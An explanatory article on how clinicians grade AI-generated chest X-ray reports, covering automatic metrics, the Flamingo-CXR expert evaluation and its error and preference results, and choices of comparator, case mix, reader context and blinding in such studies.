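# How clinicians evaluate AI-generated medical reports: error severity and preference studies

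## Radiology reports, the systems that write them, and why clinicians grade the output

In expert evaluations of AI software that writes reports on medical images, clinicians read each report, mark its errors, judge whether those errors could affect the patient, and often compare the report with one a colleague wrote for the same image. Most of this work concerns chest X-rays, partly because hospitals take so many. *Enhanced vision language framework for medical report generation using agent-based retrieval* puts chest X-rays at about 40% of the world's 3.6 billion diagnostic X-ray examinations a year. Physicians order them to diagnose and monitor disease and to check the placement of tubes and other devices.

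### What a report contains and who acts on it

A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images, writes the report for the clinician who requested the X-ray. This referring clinician may be an emergency doctor deciding whether to admit someone, or a member of an intensive-care team that has just placed a breathing tube. According to *Radiology reporting*, referring clinicians want a complete and accurate account of the relevant findings, an opinion on their likely cause, and advice on further tests where these would help. The two doctors have less and less contact, and with off-site reporting they may not know each other at all, so they communicate mostly through the written report.

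A radiology report has two main parts. The findings record what the radiologist sees, including things looked for and absent, and the impression summarizes what those findings amount to. In an invented example, the findings read, "Small left pleural effusion, larger than on the previous film. No pneumothorax. Heart size normal. Feeding tube tip in the stomach." The impression reads, "Enlarging left effusion." (A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse.) This short text includes a finding, its side and size, a change over time, an absence, and the position of a device. A report generator can get any one of these wrong independently of the others.

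Radiologists do not all agree on how much a report should include. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* compares six professional guidelines. Five recommend covering the clinical history, comparison with earlier studies, abnormal findings and a conclusion, but only three recommend reporting normal findings. Clinicians who receive reports may want more. In *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, conducted in South Africa, 112 of 144 clinicians wanted the radiologist to address every organ system whether normal or not, and 129 wanted a diagnosis in the final comment. These differences affect grading, because if a generated report doesn't mention a normal heart, one clinician will count an omission (a missing finding that should be in the report) and another will prefer the shorter report.

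### How a report generator produces text

A report generator is an AI system that takes a medical image, sometimes with earlier images and notes, and writes the report. Most current ones are vision-language models, which process images and text together. Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement in *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*. An image encoder converts the X-ray into lists of numbers that represent its visual features. A text decoder uses those numbers to predict the report one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In some designs the decoder is a general-purpose large language model, and a small connecting module converts the image features into a form the language model can process alongside words.

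If *x* is the image and *y*₁ to *y*ₜ are the tokens of the report, the model assigns the whole report a probability by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

Each factor depends on the image and on everything written so far. During training, developers show the model many X-rays with their original reports, which clinicians wrote in ordinary practice, and adjust the model to make the tokens in those reports more probable. A common source is MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of about 377,000 chest X-rays with reports from a Boston hospital. To write a new report, the system picks a likely first token, adds it to the text, predicts the next one, and continues until it predicts the end.

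This basic objective rewards likely wording and has no separate term for whether a statement is true of the patient. "No pneumothorax" appears in many chest X-ray reports, so it is probable text even before the image has had much influence. A model can also learn to write "unchanged" from the reports of radiologists who had the earlier film in front of them, without receiving that film itself. Some developers add a further stage of training against factual errors. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026) lists one system whose developers rewarded it for factual completeness and consistency. Such rewards still depend on software that can measure factual agreement between two texts, as an automatic metric must also do.

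### Three families of automatic metric

An automatic metric is a score that a computer calculates without a clinician, usually by comparing the generated report with the original. It is inexpensive and repeatable, and developers can run it on thousands of reports overnight. But this comparison treats the original report as correct, and the original may contain errors.

The oldest metrics measure word overlap and come from research on translation, summarisation and image captions. BLEU calculates the fraction of word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the original. BLEU-4 does this for single words and for runs of two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the four fractions, and applies a penalty if the generated text is too short. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length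 with that of each text. CIDEr also counts shared runs of words but gives more weight to those that are rare across the collection, so stock phrases contribute little. None of these metrics uses medical knowledge. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) repeats the standard objection that they treat all words equally, regardless of the sentence's clinical significance.

Labels for findings are a step closer to medicine. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule-based program that searches a report for 14 observations: 12 abnormalities, the presence of support devices such as tubes, and a "no finding" category. The program locates each mention, classifies it as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the mentions into one label per observation, leaving the label blank if the radiologist did not mention it. From "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" it produces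 two negative labels. The rules also have to handle hedging. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" contains a negation but expresses uncertainty, so the program tests for that kind of uncertainty before negation.

To turn labels into a score, researchers run the labelling program on both reports and compare the results across a test set. Precision is the share of positive labels in the generated reports that the original reports also have. Recall is the share of positive labels in the originals that the generated reports reproduce. CheXpert F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

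$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Many researchers now use CheXbert, a later labeller built on a neural language model, for the same calculation. Some report the score over all 14 observations and others over five of them: atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion. Both versions omit much of the report's content. For example, a small left effusion and a large right one receive the same label, as do a breathing tube in the correct place and one that has slipped too far down.

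The third family compares extracted facts, and it retains more of that detail. Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, had radiologists annotate 500 reports and used them to train a model that converts a report into a graph. The nodes are entities: either a body part or an observation, with each observation typed as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. The links are relations, of which there are three: one observation suggests another, an observation is located at a body part, or one term modifies another. In "small left pleural effusion", the graph ties "small" to "effusion" and "effusion" to its place in the body. Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, describe the metric they built from these graphs, RadGraph F1. It measures the overlap of entities and of relations between the two reports, and an entity matches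 only if both its words and its type agree. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), which still reports scores from all three families, gives the formula as a simple average:

$$\text{RadGraph }F_1=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_{1,\text{entity}}+F_{1,\text{relation}}\right)$$

The extraction step adds some error. When Jain and colleagues checked their model against radiologists' annotations, it scored 0.82 for relations on reports from the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.73 on reports from another hospital.

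Suppose a radiologist wrote "The heart is normal in size and there is no pneumothorax", and a report generator wrote "The heart is normal in size and there is a pneumothorax". Ten of the eleven words match, as do eight of ten two-word runs, seven of nine three-word runs and six of eight four-word runs, which gives a BLEU-4 of 0.81. If another generator wrote "Normal heart size without pneumothorax", its sentence would mean the same as the radiologist's but share no two-word run with it, so its BLEU-4 would be zero.

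| Metric | "…there is a pneumothorax" (wrong) | "Normal heart size without pneumothorax" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4, unsmoothed | 0.81 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Pneumothorax label | False positive | Agrees with the original |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The RadGraph values assume that the software extracts four entities (heart, size, normal, pneumothorax) from each sentence, and two relations that link the first three. The wrong sentence then loses one of four entity matches and no relation matches. RadGraph F1 ranks the two sentences correctly, but it penalizes the reversed pneumothorax less than it would penalize a mistake about the word "normal", which would also lose at least one relation because a relation matches only if the entities at both ends match. The finding label shows the reversal most clearly, but only if researchers use all 14 observations. The short version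 uses five, which do not include pneumothorax, so the error would not change that score. In a full report of a hundred words, one altered word would change the overlap scores even less than it does here.

### What a clinician can answer

To judge the medical content of reports, researchers ask clinicians, usually called readers, to grade them. They can ask a reader what is wrong with a report, how much it matters, and which of several reports is better.

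Clinicians who are asked what is wrong with a report list or count its errors. Yu and colleagues, for example, gave radiologists six categories: a false finding, an omitted finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier image that the original report does not contain, and a missing comparison that should have described a change. Clinicians who are asked how much an error matters must also judge its consequences. An error is clinically significant if it could harm the patient or change a decision about care, and the same radiologists counted significant and insignificant errors separately within each category. Clinicians who are asked which report is better take a preference test, in which they choose between two or more reports without knowing who or what wrote them and can sometimes declare a tie.

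The answers can conflict for a single report. In an invented example, an X-ray shows a new pneumothorax and an old, healed rib fracture on the right. Report A names the pneumothorax, but it puts the healed fracture on the left, slightly overstates the size of the heart, and refers to an earlier film that does not exist. Report B omits the pneumothorax but is otherwise correct. Report B is better by error count, with one error to Report A's three. A reader who weighs consequences will prefer Report A, because missing the pneumothorax could leave a patient untreated.

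An error's significance also depends on the patient, so a reader cannot judge it from the type of error alone. Omitting a small effusion may change nothing for a patient whose doctors drained it yesterday and are already watching for its return, but it could delay the diagnosis for a feverish patient with no earlier imaging. A reader who has only the two texts, and no clinical history, has to guess which situation applies.

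Preference is the easiest of the three answers to misread because it is relative. If both reports miss a pneumothorax, a reader can still prefer the one with the clearer impression, even though it is unsafe. If neither contains an error, the choice depends on length, order, or how firmly the writer commits to a diagnosis. A reader can also prefer a generated report because the original was poor. For this reason, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) classes experts' acceptance and preference as measures of effectiveness, and clinically significant errors, omissions and commissions (statements that the image does not support) as measures of safety.

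Few studies put any of these questions to clinicians. Tran and colleagues reviewed 14 report-generation models and found human evaluation in only four, among them Flamingo-CXR, a vision-language model adapted to chest X-rays. They attribute the gap to the resources that clinician assessment requires. Their literature search dates from 2024 and the sample is small, so the proportion is a rough guide to the field. Huang and colleagues searched up to May 2026 and also included other kinds of medical image and systems that help clinicians draft or restructure reports, but they excluded preprints, where much of the technical work first appears. Of the 101 studies they included, 36 reported at least one clinically relevant outcome, a broad category that includes reporting time. Their summary of the clinically interpretable evidence contains six studies with safety outcomes and two with a blinded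 expert preference.

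## The Flamingo-CXR study from design to results

Radiologists in the Flamingo-CXR study marked the errors in the model's reports and chose between those reports and the originals. The researchers, funded by Google DeepMind and Google Research, released a preprint in 2023 and a journal version in 2024. The preprint covers 554 cases, 304 from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-CXR data and 250 from a hospital group in India. The journal version has slightly different case counts and its own headline results.

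### The model, the cases and the readers

The researchers started from a small, 400-million-parameter version of Flamingo, a general-purpose vision-language model. They left its language component unchanged because retraining it led to overfitting (the model memorised its training reports instead of learning from them). They trained the image encoder and the connecting module on MIMIC-CXR and on IND1, a private collection of 263,021 frontal chest X-rays with reports from five Indian cities. The model receives one frontal image, shrunk to 320 by 320 pixels, and writes findings and an impression.

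More than 90% of the Indian training cases are normal, so a model could do well in training by writing a normal report almost every time. To prevent this, the researchers weighted each case by how rare its kind was. In simplified form, they minimised

$$\lambda_{\text{US}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{US}}\big[-w\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda_{\text{India}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{India}}\big[-w\log p(y\mid x)\big]$$

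where *p*(*y* | *x*) is again the model's probability for the whole report, and the two λ terms set the balance between the countries. The weight *w* is 1 divided by the share of normal cases in the collection if the case is normal, and 1 divided by the share of abnormal cases if it is abnormal. With 90% normal cases, a normal X-ray gets a weight of about 1.1 and an abnormal one a weight of 10.

More than half of the cases in MIMIC-CXR, the American dataset, include an earlier scan, and a model trained on all of the reports invented comparisons with earlier scans. The researchers therefore removed the training reports that mentioned earlier scans. This and other filters reduced the American training set from 222,758 examples to 90,968.

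The researchers chose normal and abnormal cases at random for the expert evaluation, and took more abnormal ones to cover a wider range of disease. Radiologists had already graded some of the American cases for *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (2023), which introduced an earlier model, Med-PaLM M. That earlier evaluation used 246 MIMIC-CXR cases and left out any whose original report mentioned several views or a past examination. Its sample therefore favours X-rays that a reader can judge from a single image, although follow-up X-rays are a large part of MIMIC-CXR.

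Sixteen certified radiologists in India did the grading, with two readers for each case. They judged the same set of cases in both tasks.

### What the readers saw and did

In the preference test, a reader opened a case and saw the frontal X-ray at its original resolution, with two reports labelled A and B. The software randomly labelled the generated report A or B. After confirming that the image was good enough to judge, the reader chose A, B or "neither is better than the other", and wrote a justification. Readers had no clinical history, no earlier scan and no side view.

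The researchers concealed the source of each report, but some clues remained in the text. One original report in the preprint's examples ends with a note that the radiologist had discussed the findings with a nurse by phone. Another mentions an urgent flag on the emergency department's dashboard. A reader who noticed either sentence could easily guess that a person had written the report.

For error correction, the reader saw the same X-ray with only one report, which could be the generated one or the original. The software asked whether the reader disagreed with any part of it. A reader who did disagree had to:

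1. select the passage;
2. give one of three reasons, namely a finding the reader did not agree was present, a wrong location or a wrong severity;
3. mark whether the error was clinically significant;
4. write a replacement for the passage.

For clinical significance, the researchers gave readers the usual test of possible harm or an effect on later care.

The Flamingo-CXR readers received no reference report, so they could find fault with the original as freely as with the generated report. In the Med-PaLM M evaluation, reported in *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI*, radiologists who graded a single generated text also saw the reason for the examination and the original findings, labelled as the reference. In the Med-PaLM M preference task, one radiologist per case ranked three generated reports and one original, with no option to declare a tie.

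The error task handled omissions poorly, so its counts mainly measure wrong statements. A reader could select the words "no pleural effusion" and replace them if the X-ray showed an effusion. But if the report never mentioned the pleura, the reader had no passage to select, and none of the three reasons for an error covered omissions.

### How many errors the readers found

The researchers divided the number of errors by the number of all reports, including those without any. The preprint gives these averages:

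| Cases | Generated: all errors | Generated: significant | Original: all errors | Original: significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, abnormal | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| India, abnormal | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| India, normal | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

On abnormal American cases, the generated reports had about three times as many errors as the originals, both in total and among significant errors. They also did worse on normal American cases. In India they did slightly better than the originals, although the difference for abnormal cases was only three errors per hundred reports. Averages this low can shift with a few readers' decisions.

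In both sets of abnormal cases, readers marked roughly three-quarters of the errors as clinically significant, in both human-written and generated reports. The generated reports therefore did worse on the American cases because they contained more errors.

In both countries, these readers found at least one error in more than 10% of the original reports on abnormal cases. Some of those errors may come from the study's design, because the "finding" category also included references to earlier scans or other views that the reader did not have. For example, if a radiologist in Boston had correctly written "worse than yesterday", a reader could count it as an error because they had no scan from the day before.

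The researchers also report that 19.9% of Flamingo-CXR reports contained at least one clinically significant error, compared with 8.1% of the original reports. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the researchers describe the first as an overall figure, while the second covers only abnormal Indian cases.

Wrong findings were the most common type of error in both the generated and the original reports. On abnormal American cases, the generated reports averaged 0.41 errors each, made up of 0.27 wrong findings, 0.08 wrong locations and 0.06 wrong severities. On abnormal Indian cases, they averaged 0.12 errors each, of which 0.09 were wrong findings and the rest were wrong severities. Errors in the original reports were mainly in findings and severity, so location was a particular weakness of the model.

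### What the errors looked like

In two of the preprint's examples, Flamingo-CXR described a pacemaker with two leads, one in the right atrium and one in the right ventricle. In the first, the original report described a single lead in the right ventricle, and the reader corrected the generated report to match. In the second, the original report and the reader both described a single lead in the right atrium. The reader classified the first error under findings and the second under location, although they were much the same, so category totals depend partly on how readers classify similar errors.

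In the first pacemaker case, the original report also described consolidation in the left lower lobe and suspected pneumonia, whereas Flamingo-CXR reported no focal consolidation and no acute process. The correction in the preprint mentions only the pacemaker. The reader may not have believed there was pneumonia, or may have missed it too. The study cannot establish which without a reference report or any clinical history.

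Other mistakes were simpler. The model reported normal pleural surfaces in a patient with a small right effusion, and the researchers note that it often under-reported findings in this way. Elsewhere it described an aorta as diffusely calcified when the reader saw calcium only at the aortic knuckle, the bulge of the aortic arch visible on a chest X-ray. The preprint lists this as a clinically significant error. It seems much less dangerous than a missed pneumonia, but each would count as one error in the same total.

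The preprint also includes examples in which readers found a significant error only in the radiologist's original report. In one, the radiologist had reported marked cardiomegaly, while the Flamingo-CXR report described the heart as "top normal" (at the upper limit of normal). The reader agreed with the Flamingo-CXR report and attributed the heart's large outline to the patient's position and the X-ray technique.

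Another of these examples is less reassuring. The original report described a large mass beside the right lung root, along with radiation fibrosis, and noted that a CT scan showed it better. The generated report described scarring after radiation and a small right effusion, but did not mention a mass. A reader corrected the original, which they thought should have mentioned fluid or thickening on the right side, and no reader marked a significant error in the generated report. If the mass was real, the study recorded the more dangerous report as the more accurate one. This was possible because the study had no category for omissions and readers did not have the CT scan that the original radiologist evidently knew about.

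### How far the errors overlapped

The generated and human-written reports mostly had errors in different cases. Among cases where readers found a clinically significant error in at least one of the two reports, only one report had such an error in 73% of the American cases and 79% of the Indian cases. The researchers write that only the human-written report had a significant error "in 17% and 40% of such cases".

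It isn't clear which cases the last two percentages refer to. If they are shares of the non-overlapping cases, the generated report contained the error in 60% of those from India, which is hard to reconcile with its lower error counts there. Shares of all cases with a significant error would fit better. The Indian cases would then divide into 40% with an error only in the original report, 39% only in the generated report and 21% in both.

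The researchers took the small overlap as a sign that radiologists and the model might complement each other, so they tested edited drafts. That inference needs some caution because readers differ in what they call an error. Two radiologists grading the same reports would also flag some different cases, and the preprint describes high variability between readers, so some of the apparent difference between human and machine will come from differences between readers.

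### Which report the readers preferred

According to the preprint, readers considered the generated report equivalent or better in 43% of American cases and 60% of Indian cases overall. The results depended heavily on whether the X-ray was abnormal. For normal Indian cases, the share was above 85%, and both readers considered the generated report at least equivalent in 77%. For abnormal cases, *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), which introduced a later Google model, reports shares for Flamingo-CXR of 42% in the US and 53% in India.

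The overall percentages therefore depend on the mix of cases, and the researchers deliberately included many abnormal X-rays. In the Indian training data, at least 90% of X-rays were normal. With that mix, the same results on normal and abnormal X-rays would give an overall figure of about 82% for India instead of 60%.

The preprint's best-known result uses a more generous count, in which a case is a success if at least one of the two readers considered the generated report equivalent to or better than the original, even if the other disagreed. More than 60% of cases in each country met this standard. The model did worst on the abnormal American cases, and both readers preferred the original in 38% of them.

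Errors alone do not explain these preferences. On abnormal American cases, the generated reports averaged 0.41 errors, so at most 41% of them contained any. Yet readers preferred the original about 58% of the time, so in a substantial number of comparisons they must have chosen it over a generated report in which nobody had marked an error. Missing detail is a plausible reason. The researchers describe the American reports as more detailed and less templated than the Indian ones. Readers in the preference task saw both reports side by side and could notice what one left out, whereas the error task gave them no such comparison.

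Ties are also hard to interpret because "neither is better" could mean that both reports were good or both were poor, and the "equivalent or better" percentages include both cases. *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), on a later family of medical models, describes a scale that separates them by letting radiologists record that neither report would lead to correct management of the patient.

### What happened when radiologists edited the drafts

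For the last experiment, the researchers reused the corrections from the error task, replacing each passage that a reader had rejected in a generated report with that reader's correction. Other radiologists then compared the edited report with the original, using the same blinded test. The comparison included only cases with at least one edit, so a reader had already found fault with every draft in the sample.

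In India, at least one reader judged the edited report equivalent or better in 80% of these cases, compared with 65% for the same drafts before editing. For the US drafts, the figure was 54% before editing. The preprint gives two values after editing, 60% in its abstract and results and 66% in its discussion, so the gain was either 6 or 12 percentage points.

Even after correction, both readers preferred the original report in a fifth of the Indian cases and more than a third of the US cases. One reason is that a correction is one radiologist's opinion, and the next reader may disagree with it or prefer the original's wording. Another is that some edits made the report more accurate but unnatural to read, for example by replacing whole sentences with a single word such as "Cardiomegaly". The researchers also cite earlier work on chest X-ray classification, in which doctors working with AI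 sometimes did worse than doctors alone because they trusted it too much or dismissed it too readily.

The procedure limited what editing could achieve. Readers replaced passages they disagreed with but were not asked to complete the report, so a finding missing from the draft could easily stay missing. Whoever wrote the original report also had access to the patient's history and previous scans, and readers could not recover that information from a single frontal image.

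The comparison also favoured the edited draft because a second doctor had checked and corrected it, while the original report was used unchanged. To separate the value of the AI draft from the value of a second look, the researchers would have needed to have the originals corrected in the same way. They did not measure time either, so the experiment cannot show whether correcting a draft is quicker than writing a report from scratch.

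### The journal version and later models

Huang and colleagues' review gives the main preference results from the journal version. At least half of the readers judged the AI-generated report equivalent or better in 233 of 300 Indian cases (77.7%) and 170 of 303 American cases (56.1%). The review introduces the work as a clinician-collaboration study, but both percentages describe AI-generated reports, not edited drafts.

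They also do not directly update the preprint's figures, because the Indian sample had grown from 250 cases to 300 and the rule was now "at least half" of the readers. This is the same as "at least one" when a case has two readers, but it requires two when a case has four. Both generated and original reports still contained clinically significant errors. Huang and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on blinded preference as very low, partly because of the risk of bias in the studies and the lack of comparable results to pool.

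Flamingo-CXR is also an old model. In *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, Google researchers evaluated its successor, Med-Gemini, a much larger general model, on 300 cases from the same Indian test set and 206 from the American MIMIC-CXR dataset. Readers considered 65% of Med-Gemini's reports on abnormal Indian cases equivalent or better, compared with 53% for Flamingo-CXR. On abnormal American cases, the two models scored 43% and 42%.

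Some newer systems address what Flamingo-CXR lacked. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Castro and colleagues, 2025) presents MAIRA-X, which is built for longitudinal reporting, the description of a patient's X-rays over time, and also reports on lines (catheters) and tubes. Evaluators of such a system need the patient's earlier X-rays too, because they cannot tell whether an effusion has grown by looking only at the current frontal image.

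## Choosing the comparison, the cases and the readers

The three Flamingo-CXR tasks (error correction, a preference test and a comparison of edited drafts) support different claims, so researchers need to decide which claim they want to test before they choose cases or recruit readers.

To show that a report generator is safe to use alone, researchers have to measure how often it makes errors that could hurt a patient, including errors on rare findings, because nobody will correct its reports. To show that its reports are as good as a colleague's, they need a generated report and a colleague's report for each patient. For a drafting tool, they need to evaluate the report that the radiologist signs after editing, and the time it takes. If a generated report wrongly says that a breathing tube sits too low, a radiologist with the X-ray on screen may correct it in seconds, but if nobody checks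 the report, someone could move a tube that was in the right place.

### What to compare the generated report with

In the simplest design, readers grade only the generated reports. For *MAIRA-2* (2024), a thoracic radiologist reviewed 20 randomly chosen reports from the model, edited, deleted or added findings, and rated the effect of each error on treatment as none, minor or significant. This is a good way to learn what kinds of mistakes a model makes, but it can't show whether the model makes many, because readers also find errors in radiologists' reports, and strict readers find more than lenient ones.

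The journal version of the Flamingo-CXR study, *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation* (2025), shows how much the comparison with original reports matters. In 24.8% of the Indian cases, both reports contained clinically significant errors. In 22.8% only the generated report did, and in 14.0% only the original. If readers had graded only the generated reports, the study would have reported clinically significant errors in 47.6% of them, which sounds disqualifying. But the originals had such errors in 38.8% of cases, so the difference was about nine percentage points. Both rates are several times higher than the preprint's error counts would suggest, probably because the measured rate also depends on how many readers look at each report and how researchers combine their answers.

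The same applies to ratings of acceptability. Harrison.ai's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an outside evaluation of the company's earlier model. Participants rated the model's reports clinically acceptable in 65.4% of evaluations, but they accepted radiologists' reports in only 79.6%.

Most researchers use the original report as the comparator because it already exists and comes from real practice. Its quality depends on who wrote it and under what conditions. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares reports from five models with original reports from a hospital emergency department in Seoul. Residents (doctors still training as radiologists) wrote most of the original reports until February 2024, when a nationwide strike by junior doctors left the work to board-certified radiologists,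 on top of their usual duties. The researchers warn that this workload may have made the original reports worse. They also warn that some radiologists may have seen the patient's CT scan before finalising the X-ray report, which would have made those reports better.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking another clinician to write a fresh report. Ziegelmayer, Marka and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of GPT-4's Chest X-Ray Impression Generation*, did this for 25 X-rays from a public collection. A fresh report lets researchers give the clinician and the model the same information. But writing one takes a radiologist's time, and a radiologist who knows that colleagues will grade the report may write it with unusual care.

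A panel of radiologists can set the standard for scoring both a model and individual radiologists. *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023) used labels from 18 American radiologists for part of its evaluation of Flamingo-CXR. Each Indian X-ray received labels from five of them, and the majority decided whether a finding was present. The researchers then scored the model and two other radiologists against those labels for six conditions. Such labels cover only the findings on the researchers' list, so they cannot show whether a whole report is clear or recommends the right next step. The panel can also miss anything the X-ray doesn't show.

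CT shows more than an X-ray does, and Lim and colleagues used same-day CT scans as their standard for individual findings. The original X-ray reports mentioned only 43.1% of the pleural effusions that CT revealed. Some of the missed effusions would have been too small to see on an X-ray, so the figure partly reflects the limits of X-rays. Requiring a CT scan also changes the sample, because doctors order CT for patients they are worried about. Only 16.3% of the scans in this study were normal.

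### Random and enriched samples

A random sample of cases shows how a report generator would perform in the practice the cases come from, but it may include few examples of a rare finding. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department*, Huang, Neill and colleagues (2023; not the Huang who led the 2026 review) randomly selected 500 X-rays. Of these, 67.2% were normal and only four showed a pneumothorax. At that rate, researchers would need about 6,250 X-rays to find 50 pneumothoraces.

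Normal cases also make it harder to tell reports apart. In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (2020), two radiologists judged which of two models' reports was closer in content to the original, for 100 randomly chosen cases. They often answered "no difference", partly because many of the X-rays were normal and both models wrote similar text.

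Researchers can instead enrich the sample by deliberately including more abnormal or rare cases, as Flamingo-CXR's did. This gives readers more to judge, but the overall error rate then describes a mix of patients that no hospital sees. To correct it, researchers calculate the error rate separately in each group of cases and weight each rate by that group's share in practice:

$$E_{\text{practice}}=\sum_k \pi_k\,e_k$$

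Here *e*ₖ is the average number of errors per report in group *k*, and πₖ is the share of that group among real patients. The Indian part of the Flamingo-CXR preprint had 50 normal and 200 abnormal cases. The generated reports averaged 0.01 clinically significant errors on normal cases and 0.09 on abnormal ones, and the originals averaged 0.08 and 0.11. Across the whole sample, where 20% of cases were normal, the generated reports averaged 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.074 errors. If 90% of cases were normal, as in the Indian training data, the average would be 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.018.

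| Share of normal cases | Significant errors per 100 generated reports | Significant errors per 100 original reports |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (evaluation sample) | 7.4 | 10.4 |
| 67.2% (the emergency X-rays above) | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| 90% (Indian training data) | 1.8 | 8.3 |

The model's advantage grows from a factor of 1.4 in the sample to 4.6 when 90% of cases are normal, although the readers' judgments are the same. But the last row depends heavily on very few observations. With two readers for each of 50 normal cases, an average of 0.01 is about one error in 100 readings. If readers had marked three errors instead of one, the generated reports' figure would have doubled from 1.8 to 3.6.

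The calculation also assumes that the abnormal cases in the sample resemble those in practice. If researchers have added cases of rare diseases, they need a separate weight for each disease. The middle row is only an illustration, because emergency patients in Chicago will have different abnormalities from patients in India. Sharma and colleagues avoided much of this problem by evaluating MAIRA-X on one set of cases matched to practice and another with more lines and tubes.

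### What the readers can see

Readers in the Flamingo-CXR study had no earlier X-rays, so they could mark a radiologist's correct "unchanged since prior" as an error. When a report generator writes the same words without an earlier image, it has invented the comparison. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) calls this a critical limitation of models trained without clinical context. Such inventions are common. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (2022) gives examples from three earlier systems, and in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of one model's reports referred to studies it had not been given. When the researchers removed such sentences from the training reports and retrained the model, these references fell by 99.8%,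 but CheXpert F1 also fell by 4.0%.

Without the earlier image, readers cannot tell a radiologist's true "unchanged" from one that a model invented. Researchers can show readers the earlier image or leave out cases whose original report makes a comparison. Lim and colleagues left those cases out and counted as a hallucination any statement that a single frontal X-ray could not support. Readers found a hallucination in 17.4% of their readings of MAIRA-2's reports. MAIRA-2's developers designed it to use an earlier image and report as well, but the researchers gave all five models only the current X-ray, so this figure applies to MAIRA-2 without those inputs.

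Some researchers give readers the original report and tell them to treat it as correct, as in the Med-PaLM M evaluation. This makes grading faster and more uniform and gives readers some clinical context they would otherwise lack. But it hides the original's errors. In the Flamingo-CXR case of the "top normal" heart, a reader who took the original as the truth would have marked the model wrong. And if both reports miss the same pneumonia, readers will count no error. Researchers can provide context without these problems by showing readers the reason for the examination and the earlier images, but not the original report.

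At the other extreme, Zanardo, Albano and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, asked readers to score reports on MRI scans of the lower spine, including the accuracy of the conclusions, without seeing the images. Readers could judge whether a report was coherent and complete, but they couldn't check it against the scan, so they could miss errors such as a description of the wrong disc.

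### Who should read

Radiologists are more likely than the doctors who receive reports to notice a faint nodule or a misplaced line, but those doctors know whether they can understand a report and what they would do with the information. A study of a drafting tool for radiologists therefore needs radiologists as readers, while a study of reports that go straight to an emergency doctor needs emergency doctors too. Seniority also matters. Sharma and colleagues assigned two senior radiologists and one resident to each report so that the results did not depend on one level of experience.

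Readers who work at the hospital where the reports come from know its style, and this can also affect their scores. In a small pilot, *Conceptual proposal for LLM-generated FDG PET/CT follow-up reports in melanoma*, external specialists scored the impressions of human and AI reports significantly differently. The study reports no such difference for the hospital's own specialists, but its sample was too small to be conclusive.

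With one reader per case, researchers cannot tell a report's faults from that reader's habits. A second reader reveals disagreement, and a third can break a tie. But each added reader means a lot more grading. Each of the three readers in Lim and colleagues' study graded 2,868 reports, six for each of 478 patients.

Before the main study, researchers can have all readers grade the same few practice reports, compare their answers, and rewrite any instruction that people understood differently. This might have prevented the one-word replacements and inconsistent error categories in the Flamingo-CXR study. Sharma and colleagues told their readers in advance not to make stylistic changes. In the Seoul study, one reader consistently gave low clarity scores to the long, list-like reports from one model, MedGemma, which a practice round might have revealed. Researchers should leave the practice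 cases out of the main study because the readers will already have discussed them.

Researchers should also keep the original report's author from grading the case. The author may recognise the wording, remember what happened to the patient, or agree with their own earlier reading. Tanno and colleagues used different radiologists because they also wanted to measure errors in the original reports. Readers can have other stakes in the result. All six readers in Huang and colleagues' emergency-department study and all three in the Seoul study were co-authors, and the Seoul paper's author affiliations include the developer of AIRead, the best-scoring model. These ties make blinding more important, though they don't make the readers' judgments wrong.

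### Whether readers can tell who wrote a report

Researchers blind readers to the source of each report by removing names and signatures, randomising the order and using the same layout throughout. Style can still reveal the source. In Lim and colleagues' study, the median report by a radiologist was five words long and the median MedGemma report was 275, so a reader who saw all six reports on a case could probably identify these sources by length. Clues can also mislead readers. One model, MedVersa, invented a statement about communicating with a physician, which a reader could easily take as a sign of a human author.

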